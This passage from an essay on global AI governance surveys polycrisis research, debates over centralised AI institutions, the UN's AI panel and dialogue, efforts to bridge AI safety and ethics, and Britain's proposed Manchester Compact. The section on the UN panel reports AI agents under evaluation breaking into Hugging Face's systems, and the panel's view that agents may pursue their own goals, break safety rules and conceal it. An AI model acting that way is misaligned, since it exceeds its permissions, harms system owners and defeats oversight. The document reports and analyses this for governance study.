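Other researchers have returned to the Club of Rome's idea of a single system of problems, which they call a polycrisis. The French sociologist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used the word in 1993, and the historian Adam Tooze popularised it in 2022. *Global polycrisis*, by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), defines it as crises in several global systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Their model distinguishes slow stresses from the sudden events that trigger a crisis. Two systems may be under the same stress, a crisis in one may set off a crisis in the other, or each may keep making the other worse.

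For example, the pandemic left many poor countries deep in debt, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then raised the price of the food and fuel they imported. Researchers can look for evidence of each link in such a chain, which makes the theory easier to test than Özbekhan's problematique. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative AI risk also combines slow stresses with a trigger.

The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the polycrisis at Davos in 2023 as "just history happening". The economist Noah Smith objected that the idea overlooks the many mechanisms that dampen a shock. Wheat prices support his objection. They soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, but good harvests elsewhere and a deal to ship Ukrainian grain through the Black Sea helped bring wheat futures back near their pre-war level within about six months. Prices fell too late to help Sri Lanka, which had already defaulted on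 its debts, although tax cuts and a ban on chemical fertiliser had done much of the damage there before the war.

If polycrisis research succeeds, it will fill a gap in knowledge, since few specialists are paid to study how their subject connects to others. But it gives nobody the power to act on its findings, and it is hard to name a government decision that it has changed.

### One central AI body or many

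A single international institution could have both the knowledge and the power to address these separated concerns together. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare such an institution with a system of several bodies. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. The governance of world trade, for example, is highly centralised, while environmental governance is much less so.

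| | One central body | Several bodies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Influences states and other institutions | May compete or contradict one another | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Cost of taking part | One set of meetings and reports | Many sets, which poor states and campaigners struggle to cover | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements |
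| Speed | Slow to set up | Small groups of like-minded states can move faster | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Brittleness | One failure, or capture by one industry, affects everything | Some can fail while others carry on | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s |
| Ambition | Has to choose between strict rules and wide membership | Reluctant powers can join some agreements and not others | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
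| Forum shopping | Harder | States can move a subject to whichever body suits them | Rich countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade and development forum and eventually into the WTO |

Forum shopping can also help. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments left the usual forum and agreed on a ban elsewhere. But Cihon and colleagues note that powerful states, above all the United States, have been the most successful at forum shopping.

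Their figures on trade show how much slower large negotiations can be. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a tariff cut of 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a cut of 38 percent. The later talks took longer partly because they involved more countries and partly because they also covered services, farming and intellectual property. A treaty covering loss of control, discrimination, cyberattacks and jobs would also be slowed by its breadth.

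Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be the best arrangement, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better efforts. The WTO, their main example of a powerful institution, also illustrates the danger. Its appeals court stopped hearing cases two months before they presented their paper, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

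They recommended watching the existing AI bodies before deciding whether to centralise, with regular checks on whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether they cooperate, and whether they try to fill gaps without being told to. A check for conflicts would need no new treaty and might have caught the clash over HFCs earlier.

For now, governments have chosen to keep AI regulation divided among several bodies. In September 2026 the G20 group of large economies backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that even China and Russia supported it. Existing regulators know their own industries, but this approach does nothing about harms that none of them covers. It may also suit the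 largest companies. Lee, Orr and colleagues, in *Barriers to Regulating AI*, argue that scattered regulation helps big technology firms present self-regulation as the practical choice and resist binding rules.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

Governments have been more willing to share research on AI than to share authority over it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance at which governments, companies and campaigners discuss the panel's findings. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and do not need UN approval for what they write. They report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but they may not prescribe policies or cover military uses.

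The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, with findings in seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights. The report therefore covers subjects from all four AI concerns, which neither the British nor the American AI office does. The panel mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do.

The panel's first shorter study, in September, connected cybersecurity and loss of control rather than just covering both. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two explanations. One is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers graver, is that the way developers now train agents can produce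 agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. Separate security and safety teams might each have considered only the explanation from their own field. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The panel also worked fast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) compares it with the UN's climate panel, which takes six to seven years over each assessment, and the biodiversity panel, which takes about three. Working this fast means weaker checking, especially of the short studies. Governments do not approve the panel's conclusions line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries, so they cannot soften them, but they may also find them easier to ignore. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and once negotiated on AI for a bloc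 of 134 developing countries, adds that four of the 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms. He also describes UN agencies competing for shrinking funds and lobbying governments to protect their mandates, which is how the fields became separate originally.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three international lawyers, compares governments' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. The lawyers saw more hope of agreement on giving every country access to AI. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes general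 calls for cooperation but no binding decisions, about as much as a two-day discussion could produce. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

The UN's AI panel is limited to AI outside the military, and its panel on nuclear war studies what such a war would do to climate, food and health. Neither is tasked with studying whether AI in military command systems makes a nuclear war more likely.

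### Bridging problems before communities

Researchers have less to negotiate than governments do, and some of them have tried to bring AI safety and AI ethics together directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the two fields can deal with their differences:

- **Radical confrontation.** Each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
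- **Disengagement.** Researchers avoid the disagreement and get on with their own work, so false ideas about the other field survive.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** The fields share conferences and committees but divide the subjects between them, and nobody examines how the parts interact.
- **Critical bridging.** People from both fields set out exactly where they disagree and work together where they can.

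The working groups at the Delhi summit look like an example of compartmentalised coexistence. This arrangement is pleasant for everyone involved, which may be why organisers of large meetings so often end up with it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two fields by starting with shared problems. They leave aside the harder job of reconciling the fields' values, and expect this work to create a joint community in time. Toxic-language filters are a good candidate. One team could measure both how much dangerous text a filter blocks and how often it blocks harmless sentences in African American English, without its members having to agree on how likely human extinction is.

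Joint work on shared problems would close a gap in research, where a side effect of one field's tools is reported only in the other field's journals. There is little evidence that this approach works. The two fields write about increasingly similar subjects, yet most close collaborators still come from the same field, so a shared problem may not be enough to bring people together. Funders could test the idea by paying for joint projects and checking a few years later whether the participants still work with each other.

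The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is also trying to connect the people who work on safety and ethics. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of the divide to its members. The association could still run separate sessions on safety and ethics, so its effect will show in whether researchers from the two fields write papers together after the conferences.

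### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the communities could cooperate on laws even if they never settle their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who hold different principles agree on a particular rule and leave the reasons open. They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. Their leading precedent is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

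Stix and Maas also give three examples from the history of technology. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and set common standards for experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s nuclear strategists kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the treaty on missile defence. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, argued bitterly in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the researchers lost a chance to influence policy. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point are weak evidence, and the first two groups may have succeeded because their problems were narrow and well defined.

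Stix and Maas propose four subjects on which AI researchers with different worries could cooperate: when to publish risky research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities manipulate people's behaviour. Some people would restrict such technology because companies exploit it now, and others because a future government could use it to entrench its values permanently.

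Mandatory reporting of AI incidents is a more recent candidate. After an event like the Medicare breach, one report could help security staff fix the hole, privacy regulators find out whose data was exposed, and safety researchers learn why the agent did it. The bill by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence also appeals to people for different reasons, but it would require far more of companies.

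Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out how far it extended. It may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. And if the parties agree only that developers should be "responsible", they have settled nothing. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certificate that a product earns by passing named tests. The coalition that defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025 shows that groups with different reasons can win a vote together, but blocking a law was easier for them than writing one would be.

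### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to write an agreement of this kind between governments. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants in a Manchester Compact when Britain leads the G20 in 2027:

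- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

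The second guardrail would help most with the gaps between institutions. A company in California had no clear duty to tell the Australian government that its agent had broken into a government server, and an international rule could create one. The compact only partly brings the separated concerns back together, because its guardrails deal mostly with loss of control and misuse. None of them mentions discrimination, and Burnham speaks of good jobs only as something AI could create.

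There is no evidence yet that the plan will work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. If the warning is right, governments could sign up to the first guardrail without knowing how to meet it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Both joined the G20 accord of September 2026, but it required little of them. The objectives that the G20 (2026) adopted with it are voluntary and include sharing information about how AI is changing occupations. Cihon and colleagues described this choice between wide membership and strict rules, and a compact that includes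 both countries will probably have to be mild.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This order delays any domestic law on reporting, even though such a law would not need China's consent and could serve as a model, as California's did for New York and Illinois.

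Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which attracted less attention. A prime minister who chairs such a committee can make the ministers for technology, work, justice and the interior deal with each other's problems. Few people have that power over the specialists, and its absence helps explain why earlier attempts at integration achieved little. The committee's success at integration will depend largely on whether it discusses jobs and discrimination or mostly hacking.

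### The case for focused talks and for resilience

All these plans assume that bringing concerns together is worth the effort, but Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, thinks that broad meetings have made agreement harder. According to Hung, as the AI summits took on more subjects, people with different worries talked past one another and gave each subject shallow attention. Hung would keep the broad meetings but add smaller ones on single problems, such as the fairness of algorithms or the privacy of training data, where agreement is easier to reach. The smaller meetings would report their results to the broad ones.

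The record of specialised agreements supports the first half of this proposal. The Montreal Protocol and the state laws on advanced AI were both adopted with a narrow subject and became stricter later. The second half is more doubtful. Parallel panels that report to a plenary session are likely to work in isolation unless somebody has the job of comparing their results. If a group on privacy recommends deleting training data and a group on fairness needs the same data to test for bias, the organisers have to notice the conflict. Small groups also need the right members, and Hung wants each one to include a mixture of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. That would help, but attending every group would cost poorer countries and small charities more.

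In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will set the pace. They call societal resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whether the cause is a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a faulty update. Preparing for the damage therefore avoids much of the argument about which cause is most likely, and people with any of the four concerns could support it.

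Resilience also helps in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which a society becomes too fragile to recover from a cyberattack. It helps much less against a permanent loss of human control, because recovery depends on people still being able to correct what went wrong. Resilience also costs money, and a hospital's managers, for example, pay for a backup system every year, while most of the benefit comes in a disaster that may never happen.

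Resilience laws also have limits on whom they cover. In November 2026, attackers who seem to have used AI tools hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, would make hospitals, power companies and water suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it did not cover government services. In response to the attack, ministers promised to review whether it should.
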